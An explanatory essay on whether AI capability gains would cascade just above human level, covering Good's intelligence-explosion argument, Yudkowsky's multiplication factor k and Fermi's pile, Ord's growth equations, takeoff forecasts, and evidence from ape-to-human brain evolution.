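# Would capability gains cascade just above human intelligence? The arguments and the few data points

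## What does it mean for capability to cascade just above human level?

A capability cascade is a hypothetical series of different improvements in a mind, or in a line of minds, in which each improvement makes the next one easier or more likely. Capability here means how well a system achieves results across some stated range of tasks. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) and concerns the range just above the best humans. Nobody has yet observed a general-purpose mind in that range for long enough to settle whether cascades happen there.

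Take an AI system slightly better at AI research than the best human researcher. It may find a few improvements that people had missed, after which the easy ones run out and each further gain costs more effort than the last. Or its early improvements may open up others of a different kind, and those may open up others again, until the system or its successor is far beyond the researcher it narrowly beat. If gains get harder, people would see superhuman systems arrive gradually and would have time to correct mistakes between one system and the next. If gains cascade, then waiting for an AI that is a little better than every human at every mental task could leave very little time to act, as the website If Anyone Builds It argues in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*

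### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

The best-known argument for a cascade comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966, usually dated to 1965 by later writers) imagined a machine that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. This mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which contribute more in turn.

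The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the argument in *The Singularity*. According to this argument, a machine more intelligent than humans is better than humans at designing machines, so it can design something more intelligent than anything humans can design. Since humans designed this first machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and if every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines results. Chalmers allows for "defeaters", by which he means disasters, active prevention, or a lack of motivation to build the next machine.

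These steps imply that each machine is more capable than the last, but the total gain could still be limited. Suppose the second machine beats the first by ten points on some scale, the third beats the second by five, the fourth beats the third by two and a half, and so on. Every machine outdoes its designer, as the argument requires, but none is ever twenty points better than the first. Good's conclusion needs the further premise that the next improvement is no harder than the improved designer can manage, which he doesn't argue for in the famous passage.

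Chalmers later called this the proportionality thesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, takes it as the core of the problem. As Yudkowsky (2013) quotes it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the thesis holds that within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If increases are measured in percentages, this is an elasticity of one, meaning that a one per cent increase in a system's intelligence yields a one per cent increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky also borrows the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics, using it for the average number of further improvements of equal size that one improvement sets off. The chain grows if k is above one and dies out if it is below one. He also gives the doubters' argument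 that most search spaces are exponentially vast and the easy improvements are found quickly, so a million copies of a great mathematician might accomplish only a little more than one.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) gives some idea of what the missing premise requires. They estimated how long human researchers would need, without AI help or extra computing power, to cross two gaps. Their median was 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human AI researcher to one that is vastly better, and 95 years to get from there to an AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. That makes the second gap five times as hard. But they also guessed that AI would be speeding up research 25-fold at the start of the first gap and 250-fold at the start of the second, and by their median dates the gaps take about four and five months to cross. In this forecast, the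 designers improve only just fast enough to keep up with the rising difficulty.

Such figures deserve little confidence as predictions. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and their 80 per cent interval for the 95-year figure runs from 2.4 years to a million. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since published a revised model, *AI Futures Model* (2025). In its median case, if better research judgment were the only thing driving progress, each doubling of the research speed-up would take about 20 per cent longer than the one before. Successive doublings got faster in 38 per cent of the simulations.

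Generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes, can shrink even when the gains in intelligence are modest. Chalmers gives an example where each machine, after two years of work as the machine experiences it, produces a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years. Physics rules out the infinity, as Chalmers notes. Some authors still reserve "singularity" or "intelligence explosion" for growth without limit in finite time, while Chalmers uses both terms for the loop that Good described, whether or not anything goes to infinity. The looser usage, very fast growth in capability driven by recursive self-improvement, is more common.

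### Cascades, cycles and insights

Good's loop is only one way a steady process can produce a gain that looks sudden. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008), written during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, distinguishes three.

In a cascade, each development leads to a new one of a different kind. His main example is farming. Because farming is settled and repetitive, it led to repeated trade, then to records of debt, and then to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, which could support specialists. He suspected that one person who spends a lifetime on a topic adds more than a hundred farmers who think about it now and then.

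He interpreted the origin of human intelligence the same way, as a series of improvements that began among our ancestors but never among chimpanzees. In his account, natural selection "fell up the stairs" without needing to speed up, because one easy improvement lay next to another. He called this an unoriginal guess and admitted that it rested on a sample of one.

A cycle, or feedback loop, is a process whose output returns as its input, so that the same kind of step repeats. Yudkowsky treats cycles as very regular cascades. Their regularity makes them measurable. An economist can watch a workshop repeatedly turn materials into goods, and goods into more materials, and work out a rate of growth. Discoveries are harder to measure because they are all different, and nobody has a common unit for counting how many it takes to produce the next.

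An insight, in his sense, is knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. The ribosome, the part of the cell that assembles proteins, is a similar case in evolution, since it could make a far wider range of proteins than it was making when it first evolved. Insights can set off cascades, but they do not quite cycle, because nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful.

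A self-improving AI doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so each step requires a new invention, as in a cascade. But each invention also improves the inventor, as in a cycle. Yudkowsky suggests ignoring the differences between the steps and asking for the average k. That is reasonable if improvements trigger one another very regularly, but the chain from farming to writing gives no reason to expect that they will. One reader complained under the essay that Hanson could accept every example in it without changing his forecast. I think the complaint is fair as far as it goes, because listing ways in which progress can jump does not show how likely a jump is. Yudkowsky conceded that predicting what will cascade "seems like a very difficult sort of problem".

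### Three claims that often merge

People who expect a sharp rise above human level may mean any of three things, and some of these could be true while others are false.

One is the runaway loop, in which AI systems improve their successors, k is above one, and growth feeds on itself. This claim applies only if machines take part in their own design.

Another is the steep slope, where small changes in the design of a mind bring large gains in capability no matter who makes them. Good believed in this too. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) started from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and supposed that one with the intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much. A "further small percentage increase in cost" would then be enough for a baby Newton or better. Human engineers do all the building up to this point, so there is no loop.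 People then teach the machine about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

He also took seriously the possibility that machines might meet a ceiling and remain "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up. In a note, he wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons would run into insurmountable problems of organisation. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, but he did not demonstrate this.

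The remaining claim is that capability may rise smoothly while its effects on the world jump. This is a threshold effect, in which a small, smooth change in an underlying quantity causes a large change in the outcome. For example, if any single mistake ruins a job of a hundred steps, a system that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes about 13 per cent of such jobs. At 99.9 per cent per step, it completes about 90 per cent. An employer would see a useless tool become a dependable one, although its accuracy on each step rose by less than two percentage points and no improvement made any other easier.

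Effects can also lag behind capability. The returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a mind achieves for a given increase in its cognitive ability, may be low in some fields. An editorial note printed with Good's 1962 essay warned that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway.

The claims are easy to confuse because each can help bring about another. A steep slope might lift a system to the point where a feedback loop sustains itself, and If Anyone Builds It describes feedback loops as a common cause of threshold effects. But evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the rest. The same page treats the difference between humans and chimpanzees as a sign that intelligence has at least one threshold. Our ancestors did not redesign their own brains, though, and Yudkowsky points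 out that all the later gains from agriculture, science and computers came without any ability to enlarge brains or speed up neurons. The human case is therefore directly relevant to the steep slope, but a runaway loop requires a separate argument about what happens when a mind can work on itself.

### How large is a level?

The phrase "a few levels above human" has no agreed unit. A level is a step in capability about as large as some reference gap, so its size depends on which gap the speaker has in mind. Chalmers concedes that his argument assumes intelligence can be compared between systems at all. The essay *Superhuman isn't well specified* objects to asking whether a model is "human level" because the question reduces a spectrum of many dimensions to a yes or a no.

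Definitions of superintelligence use very different reference gaps, so two people could agree that AI will soon be superintelligent and expect quite different things. Chalmers defines it as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, on the website Keep the Future Human, puts it beyond what large groups of top human experts could do together. The AI Futures Project requires much less than Chalmers does. Its superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

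The gap between apes and humans is the most dramatic yardstick in use, but also the hardest to divide. No living species falls between the two, so nobody can say what half of the gap looks like. The gap also reflects cumulative culture as well as differences between brains. Modern humans draw on knowledge that people have passed on and improved over generations until no individual could have invented it alone.

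The gap between a median professional and the best one is smaller, and easier to study because both can be tested. The AI Futures Project bases its milestones on this gap. Under its December 2025 definitions, a superhuman AI researcher can fully automate AI research and development, with research judgment that matches the top human researcher's. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the top human researcher in an AI project as that person is above the project's median researcher.

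Kokotajlo and Lifland's April version measures "twice the distance" on a logarithmic scale of the value of a researcher's work. If the best researcher's work is worth five times the median researcher's, then twice that gap means multiplying by five twice, so the AI's work is worth 25 times the best researcher's. The same passage also describes the step as two extra doublings, which in this example would give 20. The two readings agree only if the best researcher's work is worth exactly four times the median researcher's. The distance also depends on who is being compared. The April definitions measure researchers against colleagues in one AI company, but measure general superintelligence against professionals across a whole field. The median researcher at a company that hires selectively is probably strong, so the reference gap would be shorter. The April milestones for researchers also require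 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers in addition to the skill, whereas Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence.

Points on a capability index, which combines results from many tests or contests into a single number, look like the most exact measure. Chess has long had such an index, the Elo rating. In theory, a given difference in Elo points corresponds to the same chance of winning anywhere on the scale. That gives a point a clear meaning, but only for chess. An index that covers many tasks requires a decision about how much each task counts.

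The choice of scale can also create or hide an acceleration. Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power brings a chess program roughly linear gains in Elo, so the same progress looks steady in Elo points but requires ever larger increases in computing power. The time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR, rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long people need for them. The AI Futures Project argues that this number must eventually rise to infinity, because at some point AI systems will outperform humans at tasks of every length, though it adds that the argument depends on how one interprets the horizons. If it is right, the time horizon would rise to infinity as AI systems overtook humans at tasks of every length, even if their underlying skill were improving at a constant rate.

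## When does a chain of improvements keep going, and when does it die out?

A chain of improvements keeps going if the multiplication factor k stays above 1. Estimates of k for AI research are recent and rough, but physicists have measured it precisely for neutrons. Yudkowsky's main illustration is the first time they raised it above 1.

### Fermi's pile

In December 1942, a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi finished stacking a pile of graphite bricks and uranium lumps in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape the pile, and some split other uranium atoms. The average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another is called k.

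Suppose k is 0.9994. Ten thousand neutrons lead to 9,994 in the next generation and 9,988 in the one after that, and the chain slowly dies out. A single neutron leads on average to a total of 1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667 neutrons, counting itself. If k is 1.0006, the same sum has no limit. Each generation is slightly larger than the one before, and the reaction grows until somebody stops it.

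Fermi's pile had a k of about 1.0006 with its neutron-absorbing rods out. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky compares this with a k of 0.9994 to show how much difference one more layer of bricks can make. The pile became self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers, though someone looking only at the bricks would have expected layer 57 to behave much like layer 56.

Fermi's team knew where the threshold lay before they reached it. As the pile grew, they placed indium foil near its centre and measured how radioactive the neutrons made it. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) reports 42 counts per minute at layer 15, 470 at layer 36 and 12,400 at layer 54. The counts rise faster and faster, but it is hard to tell from them where growth would become unlimited. So Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count. The result fell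 from 390 at layer 15 to 9.5 at layer 54, along a curve that reached zero, the threshold, at about layer 56.

AI researchers have no such curve to extend. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly objected that Fermi had a precise mechanism and could state his predictions in advance, whereas the essay had no mathematical model of a self-improving AI. The pile shows that a tiny change in k can matter enormously when k is close to 1, but it gives no reason to think that k for a mind is close to 1, or that it is above or below 1.

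The pile also shows that k alone does not determine speed. At 1.0006, the reaction needs ln 2 / ln 1.0006 generations to double, which is about 1,155. Yudkowsky gives a doubling time of two minutes, so each generation took about 0.1 seconds. Fermi's own report puts the doubling time nearer one minute, which would make it 0.05 seconds. (Fermi also mentions a "relaxation time" of about two minutes, which may explain the difference.)

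Even a twentieth of a second is slow for neutrons, and a small minority of them cause the delay. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history of the bomb project, cites a May 1942 experiment by Snell, Nedzel and Ibser, which found that about 1 per cent of the neutrons from fission appear at least a hundredth of a second late, in groups with half-lives between 2.5 and 57 seconds. If one neutron in a hundred is ten seconds late, the average wait goes up by a tenth of a second.

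The reaction could not grow faster than these delayed neutrons allowed, because without that 1 per cent, k would have been about 0.99 and the reaction would have died out. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, sustain their chain reaction on prompt neutrons alone. If each generation in the pile had taken a thousandth of a second, a k of 1.0006 would have doubled the reaction in little more than a second, and nobody could have controlled it by hand.

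The pile's intensity could also grow much more slowly. With one rod a centimetre beyond its critical position, the intensity took about four hours to double. If each generation took 0.1 seconds, k exceeded 1 by about five millionths. An operator could hold the pile steady by moving a rod a centimetre or two now and then. So people could still have time to react after a self-improving AI crossed k = 1, if its k stayed very close to 1 or each round of improvement took long enough.

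### The growth equation

Most mathematical models of self-improving AI use a smooth curve instead of counting generations. The philosopher Toby Ord reviews them in a paper on the most extreme forms of growth, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Their usual equation is

dA/dt = c·A^φ

where A is the capability of the AI system, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and c sets the overall pace. The exponent φ is an elasticity. When A goes up by 1 per cent, the speed of progress goes up by φ per cent.

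Let A start at 1 and c be 1 per year, so that A starts out rising at one unit a year whatever the value of φ. These are the values of A that follow:

| Time | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 10 years | 36 | about 22,000 | none; the curve becomes vertical at 2 years |

At φ = 0.5, capability keeps rising, but its growth rate falls from 100 per cent a year to about 17 per cent by the tenth year. At φ = 1, the growth rate stays constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. At φ = 1.5, the growth rate rises, and capability passes every finite level within two years, so the curve has a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to follow such a curve all the way, because something the equation leaves out will intervene first.

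After six months the three curves differ by less than 15 per cent. They would be hard to tell apart with a noisy test of AI progress, even though one of them reaches infinity less than two years later.

The pile has φ = 1. Its c is (k − 1) divided by the generation time, or 0.0006 divided by 0.1 seconds, which gives a doubling time of just under two minutes. A constant k above 1 with a constant generation time therefore produces exponential growth. To grow faster than exponentially, k has to rise or the generations have to get shorter.

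If k stays below 1, the total gain is finite, whereas a φ below 1 slows progress in percentage terms but never stops it. Even at φ = −1, where every doubling of capability halves the speed of progress, A reaches 4.6 after ten years and would eventually pass any level. Ord points out that this unlimited growth is a by-product of the equation's simple form, and that slightly more flexible equations easily produce a ceiling. A forecaster who uses the simple form therefore assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that diminishing returns can never stop progress.

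The equation comes from economics. In a model the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, twice as many researchers working at once produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. With a fixed number of researchers, these two effects keep φ below 1.

In recent models, AI can supply the labour. If an AI system becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so every gain in efficiency also enlarges the research workforce. The exponent becomes φ = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, so the loop accelerates whenever λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce raises output by about half. If β is 0.4, φ would then be 0.6 with a fixed human workforce and 1.2 with AI doing all the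 research.

In these models A is usually computational efficiency, so growth in A means more AI researchers, each about as able as before. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. He adds that an actual intelligence explosion has yet to be modelled. This is a serious gap for the range just above human ability, because we can learn a good deal from the models about what many more researchers could do but very little about what a slightly better one could do.

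The choice of scale affects φ too. If A grows exponentially, its φ is 1, but the logarithm of A then grows linearly, so its φ is 0. Ord shows that a vertical asymptote is harder to remove by changing the scale, because if A goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. Some asymptotes do depend on the measure, however. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test.

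### Why generation time matters

A smooth equation assumes that every gain feeds back into progress at once. But AI systems have to be designed, trained and put to work before they can help develop their successors. Ord's main result concerns what happens when a mathematical model includes that delay.

In the accelerating case, φ = 1.5, suppose the system improves only once a year, adding A^1.5 to A each time. After two years, when the smooth curve has gone to infinity, A is 4.8. It then goes to 15, 76, 740, about 21,000 and, in the seventh year, about 3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite, because any finite period contains a finite number of steps and each adds a finite amount. In the seventh year A doubles about seven times, so its doubling time is under two months while its generation time is still a year. This is why Ord warns against confusing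 doubling time with generation time.

Growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. They do in Chalmers's example, where each generation takes half as long as the last. If generations instead took 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, the times would still shrink towards zero, but their sum would grow without limit. Ord proves that an asymptote occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A grow without limit in total, so even enormous gains cannot produce one if the generation times shrink too slowly.

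Ord compares two extreme processes to show how sharp the division is. In one, the nth generation takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second has an asymptote. But if A starts at 1, the first takes A to a number with 620 digits in just over two years, while the second adds only about 69 in fifty years and reaches its asymptote after about a hundred. Whether a curve has an asymptote is therefore a poor guide to how fast it rises during any period that people care about.

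Ord thinks others have neglected a class of growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't become infinite in a finite time. An example is dA/dt = A·log A. If A starts at 2, it reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and about 1.1 million after three. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the community grows. In smooth models, the class covers only a very narrow range of cases, and any tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push growth out of it. But when generations take time, it becomes the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth.

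Economists call φ = 1 a knife edge, because φ could take any value and has almost no chance of being exactly 1. People often conclude that a self-improving AI must either slow down or accelerate towards infinity, but this follows only if φ stays constant and the loop has no delay. Without those assumptions, growth can speed up for a while and then settle at a new steady rate.

Ord thinks something like that is plausible. AI development contains loops of very different lengths. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools may take seconds, improving the main stage of training takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The shortest loops cover only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, so they would probably run out of gains if nothing else changed. Each of the longer loops probably has a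 minimum length.

In the trajectory he describes, progress starts at the pace of human research. The growth rate climbs as AI takes over the work and shortens the generations. Once the generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and later it levels off as capability nears some ceiling. Growth would be faster than exponential only while the generations are getting shorter.

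As Ord stresses, none of this makes the process safe. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, people would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

### A cascade that burns out

Both k and φ can change as capability rises, so a cascade that grows at first may still die out. Suppose k starts at 1.3, meaning the first improvement sets off further improvements worth 1.3 times as much, and then falls by a tenth at every step. Its values are 1.3, 1.17, 1.05, 0.95, 0.85 and so on. If the first improvement has size 1, the steps have sizes 1, 1.3, 1.52, 1.60, 1.52 and 1.29, and keep shrinking. The steps total about 10.8 times the first improvement.

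This is a local cascade, which carries a mind a certain distance and then stops without any failure or outside intervention. If the first improvement was worth a quarter of a level, whatever gap is used to define a level, the whole run covers 2.7 levels. If k stayed at 1.3, the cascade would be open-ended. The steps would keep growing, and the eleventh would be nearly 14 times as large as the first.

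While the local cascade is under way, it can look open-ended because the steps keep getting bigger up to the fourth. The warning sign is that k, the ratio between one step and the next, has been falling since the start. But an observer would need accurate measurements of several steps to see this, and how far the run goes is very sensitive to the rate of decline. If k fell by a twentieth at each step instead of a tenth, the first three steps would be 1, 1.3 and 1.61, hardly different from before, but the whole run would total about 23 instead of 10.8.

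Ord similarly concludes from his equations that measurements over a limited range cannot settle whether growth has an asymptote, because that depends on how capability and progress are related over the whole range. He still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also look at how the elasticity has been changing and how far the generation time could fall.

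The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe how a run of this sort could end in AI research. They call it a "growth spurt". In their model, AI research has a self-sustaining acceleration when a 1 per cent rise in the efficiency of algorithms, counting every route by which it feeds back, speeds up further improvement by more than 1 per cent. That can be true at one moment and false later. (Their rough estimate is that current AI research falls short of the threshold.)

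A chain of improvements can die out because AI does not improve one of the components. Suppose that building a model involves two processes which each use half of the computing power, and AI speeds up only one of them. When that process becomes ten times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls by 45 per cent, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. When it becomes a hundred times as efficient, the factor is 1.98, and it can never get beyond 2. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by about half a per cent. Once the process is a hundred times as efficient, the same improvement adds only about a hundredth of a per cent, even if the AI is as good as ever at making such improvements.

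The other cause is a limit on how much a component can improve. If the routines that carry out a model's arithmetic already use a chip at 50 per cent of its potential, no designer can make them more than twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures, where checking takes more. If they are right, the early gains from AI research will be concentrated in particular components, and a burst of progress is likely to stall unless AI also begins to improve whatever limits the others.

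People who expect a cascade can accept all of this and still argue that the ceilings may be very high. The equations don't imply that a run would end near human level. Ord lists limits that might end it, including the physical limits of computing, the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, and gaps in the available training data. Some of these could lie far above human ability and others only slightly above it. He also allows that a run could stall early because of weaknesses in the AI that began it. Even a local cascade could matter a great deal. If a level is the gap between a median professional and the best one, an AI three levels above the best human would be far more capable than anything people have dealt with.

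### An average over unlike steps

For minds, k is at best an average over steps that have little in common, though all of these examples treat it as having a definite value at each moment, as it did in the uranium pile. Each software improvement works only once, and Yudkowsky says that this prevents a self-improving AI from growing with the pile's "almost perfectly smooth exponential increase at a calculable rate."

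Whether the chain reaction in Fermi's pile kept going depended only on the average number of new fissions each fission caused. The pile produced at most about half a watt on its first day, which by Fermi's figures for the energy of a fission means some 16 billion atoms were splitting every second. The atoms were alike and there were plenty more to split, so the luck of any one neutron made no difference. An AI may make only dozens of improvements, so luck with a few of them could affect whether the chain continues. The average from past improvements may also be a poor guide, because those improvements can't be made again and the remaining ones may be harder to find or lead to fewer others.

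With so few steps, an average can mislead even when it is correct. Suppose that four in five improvements lead to no others and one in five leads to six more. Then k is 1.2, which is above 1, but a chain that starts from a single improvement has about a 93 per cent chance of dying out, usually at the first step. If ten such improvements start separate chains, the chance that all of them die out is about 47 per cent.

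## What changed between apes and humans?

Human evolution is the only known series of improvements that took minds from ape-like abilities to science and engineering. It began among apes about seven million years ago, and both people who expect a cascade above human level and people who doubt it look to it for evidence.

### A brain three times the size

A hominin is any species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. A fossil skull shows how large a hominin's brain was, but very little about how it worked. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) lists the average volumes below. The dates are approximate.

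| Species | When it lived | Average brain volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 360–370 ml | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3 million years ago | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2 million years ago | 609 ml | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* | 1.6 million years ago | 825 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.5 million to 100,000 years ago | 959 ml | 15 |
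| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 300,000 years ago | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| Neanderthals | until 40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | until 12,000 years ago | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | | 1,330 ml | over 500 |

A chimpanzee's brain averages 405 ml. The earliest hominins had slightly smaller brains, and people today have brains a little over three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Some of these averages are based on a handful of skulls, and estimates from damaged skulls can be inaccurate. Two methods gave 870 ml and 959 ml for the same specimen from Ngawi in Java.

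Brain size matches achievement rather poorly. Hominins were making stone tools before about 2.8 million years ago, which is beyond what living apes do, but Tattersall and colleagues find no accompanying growth in the brain. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on an Indonesian island about 100,000 years ago, had a brain of about 430 ml, yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits it with sophisticated tools. Our own species' brains have shrunk by about a tenth since the Ice Age, while people invented farming, writing and physics.

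### Counting neurons

Elephants and many whales have larger brains than humans, so brain size alone cannot explain human abilities. The number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer central to reasoning and planning, is a better candidate. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by grinding brain tissue in detergent until only loose cell nuclei remain. She mixes the liquid evenly, counts the nuclei in small samples, and uses an antibody to identify those from neurons.

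*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza et al., 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human average of 86 billion. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, perhaps to control the trunk. The elephant's cortex had twice the mass of a human cortex but about a third as many neurons.

Expert estimates of the number of cortical neurons in whales differ by a factor of twelve. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated 37.2 billion from thin slices of the brains of ten long-finned pilot whales, almost twice their figure for humans. If they are right, the number of cortical neurons does not explain why humans build advanced technology and whales do not.

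Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues argue in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) that such estimates are far too high. They used the detergent method and found 3.2 billion cortical neurons in a minke whale, where an earlier study of slices had found 12.8 billion. They predict about 3 billion for the short-finned pilot whale, based on the relation between brain mass and number of neurons in whales and their hoofed relatives.

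Critics blame the high figures on small samples. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per whale, so each counted neuron represents nearly 190 million in their estimate. The critics' evidence is also limited, since their new count comes from half the brain of a single minke whale and their pilot-whale figure is only a prediction. Still, the low figures agree with counts from dozens of other mammals.

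| Animal | Brain mass | Cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion |
| Gorilla | 574 g | 8–9 billion (estimate) |
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 5.6 billion |
| Short-finned pilot whale | 2,818 g | 3 billion (prediction) |
| Long-finned pilot whale | about 3,600 g | 37.2 billion (disputed) |

Extra brain mass adds more neurons in primates than in most other mammals. By the equations that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use, a primate brain with twice the mass has about 1.9 times as many cortical neurons. For whales and hoofed mammals the factor is 1.5, because their neurons are larger and more thinly spread in bigger brains.

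Humans follow the primate pattern. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* concludes that the human brain has the mass and proportions expected of a primate with that many neurons, and is remarkable only for the total number. The fit is loose in places. The primate equation predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a brain of human mass, about 50% more than people have. But because the actual number is lower than predicted, the error is evidence against humans having an unusually dense cortex.

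But some parts of the brain grew more than others. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30 per cent of the human neocortex and 17 per cent of the chimpanzee's, according to old measurements cited in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. If the neocortex grew in proportion to the brain, the prefrontal cortex became almost six times as large.

### Genes that enlarge the cortex

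Geneticists have found several changes in human DNA that affect how many neurons the cortex produces. Some are new genes, which arose when a stretch of DNA was accidentally duplicated after the split from chimpanzees.

One of these is ARHGAP11B. Florio, Albert and colleagues (2015), in *Human-specific gene ARHGAP11B promotes basal progenitor amplification and neocortex expansion*, activated it in mouse embryos. The cells that give rise to cortical neurons multiplied, and in some embryos the normally smooth cortex began to fold. Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020) put the gene into marmosets, which are small monkeys, and reported that the foetuses had a larger, more folded cortex.

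In *Human-Specific NOTCH2NL Genes Affect Notch Signaling and Cortical Neurogenesis*, Fiddes, Lodewijk and colleagues (2018) found evidence that the NOTCH2NL genes keep stem cells dividing for longer before they turn into neurons, which eventually produces more neurons. The evidence came from mouse cells and from small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human cells.

It is hard to say how much any one gene contributed. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposed that brains grew mainly because our ancestors acquired more copies of a protein segment called DUF1220. Many of those copies lie close to the NOTCH2NL genes on chromosome 1. People who lack part of this region often have small heads, but they may be missing both DUF1220 copies and NOTCH2NL genes, so we can't tell from their condition which one matters.

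Some of the relevant changes altered DNA switches that control genes, rather than creating new genes. In *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025) replaced the mouse version of one such switch with the human version. The mice grew a larger cortex with more neurons.

ARHGAP11B cannot explain the difference between modern humans and Neanderthals, because Neanderthals also had it. A change in the protein TKTL1 might, but this is disputed. Pinson, Xing and colleagues (2022) reported that changing one amino acid in TKTL1 leads to more neurons in the frontal cortex, and that Neanderthals had the older form. Herai, Szeto and colleagues (2023) objected that some people alive today carry the older form too.

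These experiments make it more plausible that a few small genetic changes could produce a much larger cortex. They cannot show that a larger cortex was enough for human intelligence, because nobody has given a mouse or a marmoset anything like that intelligence.

### Toddlers and apes take the same tests

Comparing an adult human with an adult chimpanzee mixes the effects of a different brain with those of years of teaching. Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues reduced this problem in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by testing very young children. They gave the same set of tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans.

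The physical tasks involved tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and working out simple causes. Children and chimpanzees both succeeded on about 68 per cent of the trials, and orangutans on about 59 per cent. The social tasks involved copying a solution, communicating, and understanding what another individual was trying to do. Children succeeded on about 74 per cent of these trials and the apes on 33 to 36 per cent. The gap was especially wide in social learning, where children usually copied the solution an experimenter had just shown them and the apes rarely did.

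A child of that age already has a brain about four-fifths of its adult size, which is more than two and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's. If a bigger brain improved every ability, the children should have done better on the physical tasks as well.

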